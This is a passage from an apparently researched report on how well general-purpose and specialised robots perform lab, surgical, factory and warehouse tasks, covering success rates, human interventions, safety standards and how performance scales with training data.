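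The best-known early case is a robot arm on a wheeled base that worked in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Liverpool. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how it searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days without a person directing it. A statistical search method adjusted ten variables, using the results of each batch to choose the next. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

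Andrew Cooper, who led the project, told Chemistry World that the robot performed about 6,500 operations in these experiments. At first it failed several times a day, and the team took a year to get it running for days at a time. This was hard because even a robot that gets 99.9 per cent of its operations right would fail six or seven times in 6,500. To have an even chance of finishing without a failure, it could fail only about once in 9,400 operations.

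Burger and colleagues call their approach "automating the researcher rather than the instruments", and they expect it to work in ordinary laboratories on other problems. But the search method chose only what to mix, and people had programmed how the robot handled the vials and instruments. A student could not do 86 experiments a day, but she could use the balance in a different laboratory on the morning she arrived. The robot would have needed an engineer's help to do the same.

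*Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing laboratory robots mostly depend on fixed instruments and predefined scripts, so they are poorly suited to jobs such as picking up a small tube by sight.

### Weighing and pouring

Newer systems rely more on cameras and AI models, so they can cope with some disorder. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robot that took about 45 seconds per run to weigh out a solid and dissolve it. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time when the equipment stood in its usual places. When the researchers added beakers of several sizes to the bench, the success rate fell to 94 per cent, tripling the failure rate.

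The robot's average weighing error was 0.08 grams in the tidy layout and 0.11 grams in the disturbed one. An error of 0.08 grams in the 7.3 grams of salt from the earlier example would change the strength of the solution by about 1 per cent. That would be acceptable in many first-year practicals but poor work in analytical chemistry, where a good volumetric flask is accurate to within 0.1 per cent.

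Small quantities are much harder to weigh. *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (2026) tested a robot on samples of 15 milligrams, less than a fifth of AgentChemist's average error. The researchers used simulation to design the robot's spoon and control policy together. On powders like those in training, this spoon reduced the robot's average error by 58 per cent compared with a standard one.

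The robot had trouble with unfamiliar powders, especially those that clump. The angle of repose, the steepest slope at which a heap of powder stays in place, is a simple measure of clumping. The training powders had angles between 28 and 41 degrees. The average error was more than twice as large with sodium bicarbonate, at 43 degrees, and more than nine times as large with flour, at 51 degrees. The special spoon still performed better than the standard one on all three unfamiliar powders.

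A standard spoon suits a human wrist and fingers, so a robot that has to use a student's tools starts at a disadvantage. A laboratory that only needs powder weighed can give the robot a more suitable spoon. The disadvantage matters more when judging whether a robot can match people's college-level skills, because a graduate can use whatever spoon is available.

Transparent glassware is another common difficulty. *MATTERIX* (2026) presents a simulated copy of a chemistry laboratory where researchers can develop a robot's skills before trying them on a real robot. In real tests, a robot trained this way poured water from a beaker successfully 90 per cent of the time, although the amounts differed from those in the simulation. It picked up and placed laboratory objects successfully in 9 of 12 trials, so few that its true success rate could be anywhere between about 43 and 95 per cent.

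*RoboChemist* (2025) scored both whether the robot completed a task and whether it followed the rules for doing the task properly. The second score is useful because a robot could deliver the right solution after waving an open bottle of acid over the bench, and a demonstrator would not give a student full marks for that. The robot also attempted whole experiments that were new to it, such as adding water to calcium oxide, a reaction that gives off enough heat to make the water hiss.

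Pipetting is the obvious gap in the real-robot results above. None shows that a general robot can pick up an ordinary hand-held pipette, draw up 20 microlitres and release it without a bubble. Large laboratories routinely use automatic pipetting machines, but these are enclosed units with racks in fixed positions.

### Practice in simulated laboratories

Robots have little laboratory data to learn from. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *LabVLA* that the large collections of robot recordings rarely include pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. Recording new examples in a real laboratory is expensive because it requires specialised instruments, expert supervision and safety procedures. They conclude that people still do almost all bench work.

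Several groups have turned to simulation instead. Liu and colleagues built twelve simulated tasks from biomedical laboratories, such as putting a flask on a shaker, and recorded 30 demonstrations of each. Their software replayed the demonstrations with different lighting, camera positions, speeds and movements, and kept only the replays that still succeeded. Training on these extra examples raised the average success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 40.4 to 71.8 per cent. Physical Intelligence's π0 improved much less, from 37.3 to 44.1 per cent. Across three policies, the method improved results in 26 of the 36 policy-task combinations, but placing things precisely remained a weak point.

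Ren and colleagues worked on a larger scale, generating 10,000 simulated laboratories. Their policy had the highest average success rate of the policies they compared on LabUtopia, a benchmark of 30 simulated laboratory tasks. But their simulator represents a liquid as a coloured shape inside the container, and moves it to the other container once the pouring step succeeds. A policy can learn from this to tilt a beaker over a flask, but not to slow down as the water nears the fill line, which is the part students get wrong.

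*LabDex* (2026) sets robot hands tasks close to those in a student practical, such as tipping all the sodium chloride from a weighing funnel into a round-bottomed flask, stirring with a glass rod, and returning a test tube to its rack. The real-robot studies above each used their own set of steps, so their results are hard to compare.

### A gallbladder operation without a surgeon's hands

Surgeons already use robots in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, but control every movement themselves. The most impressive clinical result is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained one of these robots, the da Vinci, to do part of a gallbladder removal by itself. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders they tested it on, none of which had appeared in training.

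The robot did the middle part of a gallbladder removal. It had to find the artery and the bile duct, put three clips on each and cut between the clips. It did not separate the gallbladder from the liver beforehand or take it out afterwards. The researchers used pig organs bought from butchers.

Like the robots described earlier, SRT-H has a planner and a policy. Every three seconds, the planner examines recent images from inside the operating area and chooses the next instruction in words. If the robot has gone slightly wrong, the planner sends a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), people recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some, they deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned a gripper, then showed how to recover.

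This training evidently worked. In one case the robot was about to clip both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner picked the right correction only 70 per cent of the time when the researchers tested it on its own. The robot probably succeeded anyway because it could look again three seconds later and try another correction.

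Eight successes in a row are strong evidence that the system works, but weaker evidence of how often it works. A robot with a true success rate of 69 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding all eight times. But the task had 17 steps, so the robot completed 136 steps in all. If the steps are independent, a success rate below about 98 per cent per step is unlikely.

SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than the one expert surgeon in the comparison, although its movements were smoother. The lead engineer, Axel Krieger, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that people could step in. Nobody had to correct it, but it paused for people to load new clips and change its tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon. The team planned to test it next on living pigs, which bleed and breathe.

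### From the practice pad to real tissue

Medical students practise stitching on artificial pads before they touch a patient. A later experiment from the same university shows that practising on artificial materials can work badly for robots. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such materials to do two short tasks, picking up a needle and cutting a clipped duct or artery. They then ran each policy 20 times in each setting, including on real animal tissue.

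Policies trained only on artificial materials often misjudged depth on real tissue or targeted the wrong tube. Doubling the number of needle demonstrations on artificial materials from 500 to 1,000 made the policies slightly better on the pad but worse everywhere else.

Adding videos of surgery to the training data raised the average success rate at cutting by about 42 percentage points on normal tissue and 23 points where the anatomy was unusual. The videos do not record how the instruments moved, so the researchers estimated the movements from the pictures, with an error of 6 to 10 millimetres. In the needle task, the gain almost disappeared when they removed the estimated movements and kept the pictures, so the policies were learning something about how to move, not just what real tissue looks like.

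Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the videos, success rates on real tissue could still be much better. All the tests used one model of surgical robot, so they don't show whether the skill would carry over to another machine or operating theatre.

### General robots with patients

In 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego gave ordinary surgical instruments to commercially available humanoids, which, unlike the da Vinci, were not built for surgery. The university's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two gallbladder removals, one by a humanoid with a human assistant and the other by two humanoids side by side. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely throughout.

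| | SRT-H | The San Diego humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Built for surgery | General-purpose, with adapters to hold the instruments |
| Control | A learned planner and policy | A surgeon, by teleoperation |
| Work done | Clipping and cutting | The whole gallbladder removal |
| Tested on | Eight organs from dead pigs | Two live pigs |
| Speed | Nearly 41% slower than one surgeon | Much slower than specialised surgical robots |
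| Help during the test | People loaded clips and changed tools | People recalibrated the robots several times |

The humanoids are about 1.5 metres tall and fit into an existing operating theatre. They weigh 27 kilograms, while a specialised system weighs roughly 800. One of the surgeons considered them just as precise as a specialised robot. They showed that a general-purpose body can hold the tools and make the movements, but the skill came from the surgeon. SRT-H performed part of one operation using its own skill, but its body can only do surgery. Neither experiment tested a general-purpose robot performing surgery on its own.

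According to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), clinical use of the humanoids is still years away. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

Simpler clinical jobs may be a better comparison with a student. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a robot trained in suture following, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews. The researchers used inexpensive, general-purpose hardware and a modest number of demonstrations, but ran only one live trial alongside a surgeon.

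There is even less evidence for nursing skills. Figure has shown its humanoid picking a single pill out of an organiser while its hand hid the pill from its head cameras. The company gives no success rate for this or for its 5-millilitre syringe demonstration. A nurse giving an injection also has to read the prescription, draw up the drug, remove air bubbles and find a vein in someone who may flinch. For physical examinations, UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now* shows a humanoid about to scan a patient with an ultrasound probe, again as part of work on teleoperation.

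None of the autonomous systems here worked on a patient who was awake. This leaves out much of what nursing students learn, such as changing a dressing while watching the patient's face for signs of pain.

### Workshops and studios

Engineering students have to connect cables and assemble parts with tools, and general robots have done badly at both. The systems that failed with the plug and the camera tripod, described earlier, had no specific preparation for precise assembly. Generalist's GEN-1, which trains on each task, has done better at practical jobs, including fixing vacuum cleaners.

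Figure's humanoid has also picked metal parts out of a box from the company's own factory, even though the parts overlap and shift as the robot reaches in. This is a workshop skill, though a minor one. An engineering student would go on to measure the part, clamp it and drill a hole in the right place. A factory machine can drill far more accurately than any student, but only after somebody has programmed it and fixed the metal in position.

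Robots in the arts have also been specialised. In 1984 Waseda University in Tokyo completed WABOT-2, a humanoid that read sheet music through a camera and played it on an electronic organ. It was built for keyboard playing, much as the Liverpool robot's programs were written for photocatalyst research. A music degree also involves rehearsing with other people and changing an interpretation when a teacher objects to it. Xueba 01's doctoral programme in Shanghai could eventually test skills like these.

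### A fair practical exam

No research group appears to have given a general-purpose robot and a class of students the same practical exam, so the following design is a proposal.

The exam would take place in a teaching laboratory that the robot's developers had never visited, with a balance and a centrifuge that were not in its training data. Each candidate would get a one-page instruction sheet and an hour to prepare a salt solution and spin down a sample. The sheet would differ from the usual procedure in one way, for example by telling candidates to dissolve the salt in warm water and let it cool before filling the flask to the line. Twenty students who had passed the previous term's course would take the exam under the same conditions.

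Candidates would leave their solutions in numbered bottles, and a technician who didn't know which bottle was whose would measure the strength. If full marks required an error below 1 per cent, AgentChemist's average weighing error would be slightly too large, even without any mistake in measuring the water. Two examiners would mark technique and safety from video, so they would know which candidate was the robot. A planner as slow as Astra could easily use up the one-hour limit.

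The examiners would also count every intervention, including spoken hints and anything a person picked up or moved for the candidate. They would record the hours engineers spent in the room beforehand, because a robot that needed two days of calibration would not be doing what a student does. An emergency stop would end the attempt.

The robot would need to repeat the exam in perhaps ten laboratories, each with different equipment and students. Even if it passed in nine of them, its true pass rate could be little more than 60 per cent.

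Medical schools already test students in much this way. In an objective structured clinical examination, a format that dates from the 1970s, students move between timed stations, and examiners mark them all against the same checklist. A robot could go through the same stations, taking blood pressure or changing a dressing, with actors playing the patients.

The rule on interventions would be the hardest to write. A strict count would include every time someone loaded a clip for SRT-H, but surgeons get the same help from a nurse without it counting against them. The fairest rule would allow the robot whatever assistance the students had and count any further help as an intervention.

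## Robots in daily commercial use

A company that uses robots has to decide how much human help to pay for. One worker can look after many robots if they need help with one item in a thousand, but the company may save very little if they need help with one item in four. Daily commercial use is therefore a harder test than a demonstration, provided we know how much help the robots get.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, rates 14 tasks on a five-level scale. For each task, it assesses whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not. It excludes machines that follow a fixed script or depend on remote control.

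| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
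| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, with severe limits | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two levels, but only one of the eleven handling tasks is. Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or forgiving. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but it can't pick up a glass if it misses by 10 centimetres. Warehouse picking doesn't tolerate such errors either, but a company can design the warehouse around the robot.

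The lowest ratings reflect how much of the work people still did. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drove in all the screws. Restaurant chefs used robot arms to cook meat on a griddle after people had peeled and cut the ingredients. Later experiments with air fryers and camera tripods leave both ratings roughly unchanged.

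Robots have made more progress with laundry. In February, the main evidence that a robot could fold laundry in an unfamiliar home was a Physical Intelligence model that had folded 50 new items in one such home. Figure later tested its robot in 30 rented homes, providing much stronger evidence that the skill transfers to new homes, although the robot still failed too often for most customers.

### Picking and packing at Amazon

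Amazon has published enough about its failures to check the highest rating. The company has more than a million robots, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), but most only move things. Many drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. Only a few thousand are arms that handle goods.

One of these arms, Vulcan, takes items out of crowded fabric compartments, the highest of which are about 2.4 metres up. Amazon developed it partly so that workers would not have to climb ladders. Between January and March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 per cent. It also passed about 19.4 per cent of requests to people because its software could not plan a way to get the item out. If it attempted all the rest, it completed

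0.806 × 0.909 ≈ 0.73

or 73 per cent of requests, and people had to deal with more than a quarter. A failed pick can also send the whole set of shelves on an extra trip to a human worker, which adds to the traffic on the warehouse floor.

Rivière and Denain required more than 99 per cent reliability for this task and wrote that Vulcan needed human help only in rare cases. They based their reliability estimate on interviews with roboticists. Amazon's figures are almost a year older than the rating, and Vulcan has probably improved, given that Amazon plans to use it more widely in 2027. Even so, the rating seems too high for Vulcan, given these figures. It fits Boston Dynamics' Stretch better. Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, although an employee has to move it into position.

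Putting things away is difficult too. In *Stow* (2025), a robot made 100,000 attempts to pack items into the same kind of fabric compartments in a working warehouse, and people checked the results. The robot did well when it could slide an item into free space or put it on a stack, but worse when it had to sweep other items aside to make room.

Learning from daily work helps robots, though the gains can be small. Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels from a pile. Engineers used records of its past attempts to train a model that predicts which grasps will work. Robin's success rate then rose from 92.28 to 93.73 per cent, which removed about a fifth of the failures.

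Amazon is now trying a more general approach. In December 2026, its new robotics model, FAR-1, was running on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. This puts a foundation model into real operations, but on fewer than one in 2,000 of Amazon's robots. The figure also does not show how often those 500 robots need help.

### A car factory and a laundry

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 robots picked up sheet metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional industrial robot welded them. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs. Here’s the ROI* says the Figure robots had to place each part to within 5 millimetres.

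Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of work over 11 months. Fortune (2025) found that the robot at the plant practised only outside working hours until March 2025, so the robots were not in production for all 11 months. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks for one robot.

Figure wanted each welding cycle to take at most 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. Figure also aimed to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly in each shift, with no human interventions. At exactly 99 per cent, about 900 of the 90,000 parts would have been misplaced. The company's list of highlights includes the robots' 1.2 million steps but not the number of interventions.

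The published totals work out to about 150 seconds of robot time per car. The robots may have been slower than the target or spent much of that time waiting for the production line. BMW still evidently saw enough promise to plan more humanoids at its Leipzig plant from summer 2026. Figure has retired the model that did the work.

DYNA Robotics has stronger evidence of reliability, though on an easier job. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months and that 99 per cent passed a quality check, leaving about 2,000 to be folded again. In a separate 24-hour run, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human help.

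DYNA said the robot worked at about 60 per cent of a person's speed. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, which implies that a person would need about a minute for each. Either the fold was elaborate or the comparison overstated the robot's relative speed.

Long hours can make up for some slowness. In a 20-hour day, a robot working at 60 per cent of human speed does 12 hours of human work, or one and a half ordinary shifts, but a robot five times slower than a person does only four hours. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower, so many would not match one full-time worker. Long hours also would not help a slow robot finish its work in a one-hour laboratory class.

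### What people buy humanoids for

Humanoid robot shipments are growing very fast. Companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports just over 13,000 for all of 2025.

Most of these robots do not do the kind of work that a graduate or a factory worker would. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, and that over 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and producing training data. About 19 per cent went to service and guidance jobs, such as helping customers in shops. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots between them. By comparison, more than five million industrial robots are already at work worldwide,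 according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by AWS.

Other analysts give different totals. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids in the same six months, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) notes. Estimates of how the robots are used differ even more. TechNode (2026), reporting the 19,100 figure, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, while Counterpoint's factory, warehouse and service shares add up to only 37 per cent.

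Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as "commercial". China has a busy market in renting out humanoids as performers, and a robot that dances at a shop opening could count as either commercial or entertainment. IDC (2026), another research firm, supports Counterpoint's picture, finding that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85 per cent of deployments in 2025.

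Counterpoint reports that visitor-facing jobs in parks, shops and public places produced most of the growth in the third quarter. It also reports groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, and a scheme by Galbot and the delivery company Meituan to use robots in pharmacies. Sales of robots that greet visitors are little evidence of whether a robot could manage a laboratory practical, because greeting doesn't require picking anything up, though optimists think these commercial jobs will give robots the experience they need for harder ones.

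### What the numbers leave out

A robot can appear to work alone while a person controls it from another room. Loki Robotics said that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but acknowledged that many unusual situations required teleoperation. It did not say how often, so an operator might have taken over once a week or every ten minutes. Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, proposes a commercial test for humanoids: customers must keep paying for useful work that a robot does without a hidden human helper.

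Human help can also include clearing up after a robot's mistakes. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot had to move 30 bags from a bin into boxes, with one minute for each bag. Sometimes it grasped several bags at once or left one sticking out of its box. After every attempt, successful or not, the testers removed the bag the robot had been trying to move. This is a reasonable way to measure single attempts, but on a working line a badly packed bag would still be there when the next one arrived.

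Robots that work in a fixed layout also depend on engineering work that a count of successful picks leaves out. Amazon's older mobile robots, for example, follow a grid of markers on the warehouse floor. *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) explains that changing a traditional industrial robot's task usually means collecting more data and doing more engineering. A robot in a college would need this work again whenever someone rearranged the room.

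Companies also publicise successes more than withdrawals. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a set of robotic arms that combined three workstations into one. Greenawalt (2025) wrote on Amazon's website, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, that it could already handle about 75 per cent of the types of item Amazon stores and would become a core technology for same-day delivery. Amazon had developed it in just over a year, instead of the usual three or more, and was testing it at one site in South Carolina.

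Four months later, Amazon added a note to the article saying that it was no longer using Blue Jay. It gave no reason, but said that the underlying technology would continue to support employees. Dropping a robot after a trial is normal and may have been sensible. But anyone who counted Blue Jay as a deployment in October would have been wrong by the end of February. The 75 per cent figure did not indicate that this might happen, because it measured the variety of items, not how reliably the robot handled them.

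### Working among people

A fast industrial arm usually works inside a fence and stops when somebody opens the gate. Without a fence, the robot has to detect contact and limit its force. In an Amazon article, Aaron Parness, the company's director of robotics AI, calls typical commercial robots "numb and dumb". He says that when they hit something unexpected, they either make an emergency stop or smash through it. Amazon's Vulcan robot has force sensors that let it push gently against the contents of a compartment, but it still works in an area closed to people.

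The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits in 2016 for arms that share a workspace with people, in a document called ISO/TS 15066. They vary by part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons of steady pressure, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that for a brief impact. A simple model converts a force limit *F* into a maximum speed:

v = F / √(k × m), where 1/m = 1/(person's mass) + 1/(robot's mass)

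Here *k* is the stiffness of the body part the robot hits. The document uses 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest and 40 kilograms for the person's effective mass. An arm whose moving part has an effective mass of 5 kilograms can travel at up to about 0.84 metres per second. If a 60-kilogram humanoid walks into someone with its whole weight behind the impact, the limit drops to about 0.36 metres per second, a quarter of normal walking speed. This is only a rough guide for humanoids, because ISO designed the method for arms. Padding would raise the limit, and good sensors could prevent the collision.

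A two-legged robot can also hurt people by falling. Cutting the power makes an arm bolted to the floor safer, but it makes a robot that has to balance collapse. If a 1.7-metre robot tipped over like a rigid pole from a slight lean, it would fall in just over a second, and its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). To fall more safely, the robot has to detect the loss of balance early, bend its legs to lower its weight and turn away from anyone nearby. All of this requires power, so its emergency stop can't simply switch everything off.

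Safety standards have been slow to cover robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, but wrote it for robots that do not need to balance. That year, an ISO group was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that do. Even the finished standard would be written for workplaces, where an employer can train staff and keep visitors out more easily than a college can.

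Wheeled robots avoid much of the problem. Aethon's delivery robots already travel between hospital floors, and WHILL's self-driving wheelchairs carry passengers at Narita Airport in Japan. Both can stop without falling over. But Aethon's robots move at less than 3 kilometres an hour, and neither machine has to pick things up from a crowded bench, as a robot student would need to do while people moved around it.

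In a teaching laboratory, twenty students carry glassware past one another, leave bags on the floor and move the stools. A robot there would have to slow down or stop whenever somebody came close. It would also have less help than a warehouse robot, which can pass a difficult item to a worker whose job is to take it. If it needed help as often as Vulcan did in early 2025, it would need it about 13 times in a 50-step practical, from a demonstrator who also had to look after the rest of the class.

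## How much data and what hardware it would take

Most robot companies expect their machines to need help less often as they are trained on more data. Language models improved greatly as developers trained them on more text, and robots have had far less data to learn from. The size of that gap depends on how one compares a page of text with a minute of movement.

### Where the 100,000 years come from

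The best-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model.

It is easy to reconstruct a figure of this size. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes that an adult reads 300 words a minute and that each word takes about 1.3 tokens. There are 8,766 hours in a year, so someone who read day and night would get through

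300 × 60 × 8,766 × 1.3 ≈ 205 million tokens a year.

At that speed, 100,000 years of reading comes to about 20 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large language model in 2025. Sawtell-Rickson's own estimate is 20,000 years, or about 4 trillion tokens.

Goldberg compared the 100,000-year figure with the largest robot dataset then reported, which held about one year of recordings. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet has almost none. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he notes that eight hours of operating a robot remotely produces only eight hours of data. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, so 10,000 operators each working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to record it.

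The one-year figure went out of date within three months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, the company had 500,000 hours (57 years). But these recordings mostly show people using wearable devices. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks has only 3,500 hours.

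### What a straight line promises

Companies pay for all this data because they have found scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of data, computing power or parameters behind it. For GEN-0, Generalist uses a power law:

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the model's error when it predicts the next movement, and D₀ and α are constants that fit the measurements. Taking logarithms gives

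log L = α log D₀ − α log D

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Every doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the error by about 7 per cent, and halving it would take 1,024 times as much data.

A line like this lets a company estimate the effect of a larger dataset before paying for it. Figure trained four models on increasing shares of its human recordings, with the largest share eight times the smallest. According to 腾讯科技, the largest model's error could be predicted from the smaller runs to four decimal places. The prediction missed by 0.54 per cent of the total change in error across the range of dataset sizes.

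The fit is impressive, but it covers only an eightfold range, or three doublings, and the trend may not continue for ten more. Figure also measured how well the model predicted movements, not how many beds it made. Even when the average error is small, an error as the gripper closes can ruin the task.

Model size can also limit the gains from more data. In Generalist's tests, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the testers did not know which model was running. But data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The average failure rate fell from 36 to 1 per cent while the dataset roughly doubled, and Generalist also changed its training methods.

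*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, measured a robot's success on real chores in unfamiliar rooms. Xiaomi has more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people working with hand-held grippers, and trained the robot on up to 20,000 of them. Without the recordings, the robot succeeded 26 per cent of the time. With 2,500 hours it reached 53 per cent, with 10,000 hours 69 per cent, and with 20,000 hours 75 per cent. The last doubling of the recordings added six points, while doubling the model from 5 to 10 billion parameters added four.

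### A worked example

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report enough figures in *Open-HumanWAM* to extrapolate how performance changes with more data. They pretrained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video of people, gave each model the same robot demonstrations, and tested it on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In the hardest version, the background, lighting, clutter and table height changed at random.

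Success there rose from 21.5 per cent with 100 hours of video to 42.9 per cent with 50,000. The rise was close to linear in the logarithm of the hours, at about 7.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. If this trend continued, the robot would reach about 77 per cent with 100,000 years of video and 95 per cent with about 21 million years.

This calculation illustrates the risk of extrapolating. It isn't a forecast, because it holds the model and the training method fixed, and engineers change both all the time. The team's finished model, trained on the same number of hours of human video, scored 68.9 per cent on the benchmark's randomised test. A version that also trained on robot data and took a picture of the goal as input scored 84.6 per cent.

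The variety of the data matters as well as the hours. Ma and colleagues compared datasets that gained new tasks and scenes as they grew with datasets that covered all the tasks and scenes from the start. The robot learned less from 100 hours covering 62 tasks than from 100 hours covering 2,288. Both kinds of dataset ended at the same 5,000 hours, so the faster improvement with the first kind mainly reflects its worse start.

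### The price of precision

Laboratory work often needs a robot to be accurate to a millimetre or less, and here the scaling results are much less encouraging. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance. At each clearance the failure rate followed a power law:

failure rate ∝ N^(−k)

N is the number of demonstrations. With 10 millimetres of clearance, k was 0.72, so the arm needed about 2.6 times as many demonstrations to halve its failures. With 4 millimetres, k was 0.19, and it needed about 38 times as many.

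Xu and colleagues also estimated a limit of 2.35 millimetres, below which no number of demonstrations would help. A plug fits its socket far more closely than that. But the limit depends on the whole system rather than the task, so better sensors or demonstrations would lower it. The team's tests without the wrist camera showed how much a single sensor can matter. All the experiments used one learning method in simulation, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to a real robot.

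### Forty-eight years of video

Figure pays members of the public to film themselves doing tasks such as cooking, changing oil and clearing restaurant tables. The app they use has 44,000 weekly users, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. By the time of that announcement, the company had received more than 16 million videos and paid out $15 million, or about 94 cents a video.

The app then took in 30 minutes of video every second, and Figure later raised the figure to 35. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

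35 × 86,400 / 60 = 50,400 hours a day

or 5.75 years. At this rate Figure would collect 100,000 years of video in about 48 years. One day of uploads is as long as the whole Open-HumanWAM dataset. It also means that, on average, 2,100 people are filming themselves at every moment of the day and night. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would shorten 48 years to about six months but require 210,000 people filming at once.

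Figure removes poor recordings, fraud and near-duplicates from the uploads before using them to train robots, and does not publish how much remains. Ma and colleagues kept 48 per cent of their raw video after cutting idle stretches and clips where the hands left the picture. If Figure kept the same share, the 48-year estimate would rise to about 100 years.

More fundamentally, software has to estimate how the hands moved, as it did for the surgery videos, and robots learn much less without those estimates. When Ma and colleagues trained on video alone, their robot succeeded in 3.6 per cent of the randomised trials at one stage of training. Adding hand-movement labels to half of that video raised this to 16.3 per cent. *Ego4WAM* (2026) found that video without any movement labels still improved results on RoboDojo, but only from 3.15 to 9.45 per cent.

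The comparison with language may also be too pessimistic, because robots don't have to learn everything from recordings of movement. Many start with a model that can already recognize a flask, and GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted in Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, prefers to compare robot data with the datasets for models that handle both text and images, which he estimates are ten to a hundred times larger.

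People learn from far less data. A 22-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 128,000 hours, or 15 years. Index takes in that much video in two and a half days, and GEN-1 has trained on nearly four times as much. A graduate also has advantages not reflected in those hours, including an inherited nervous system, a sense of touch and the freedom to try things and see what happens. Still, graduates prove that a learner can acquire college-level manual skills without 100,000 years of data, though engineers don't know how to build such a learner.

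### Ways to close the gap

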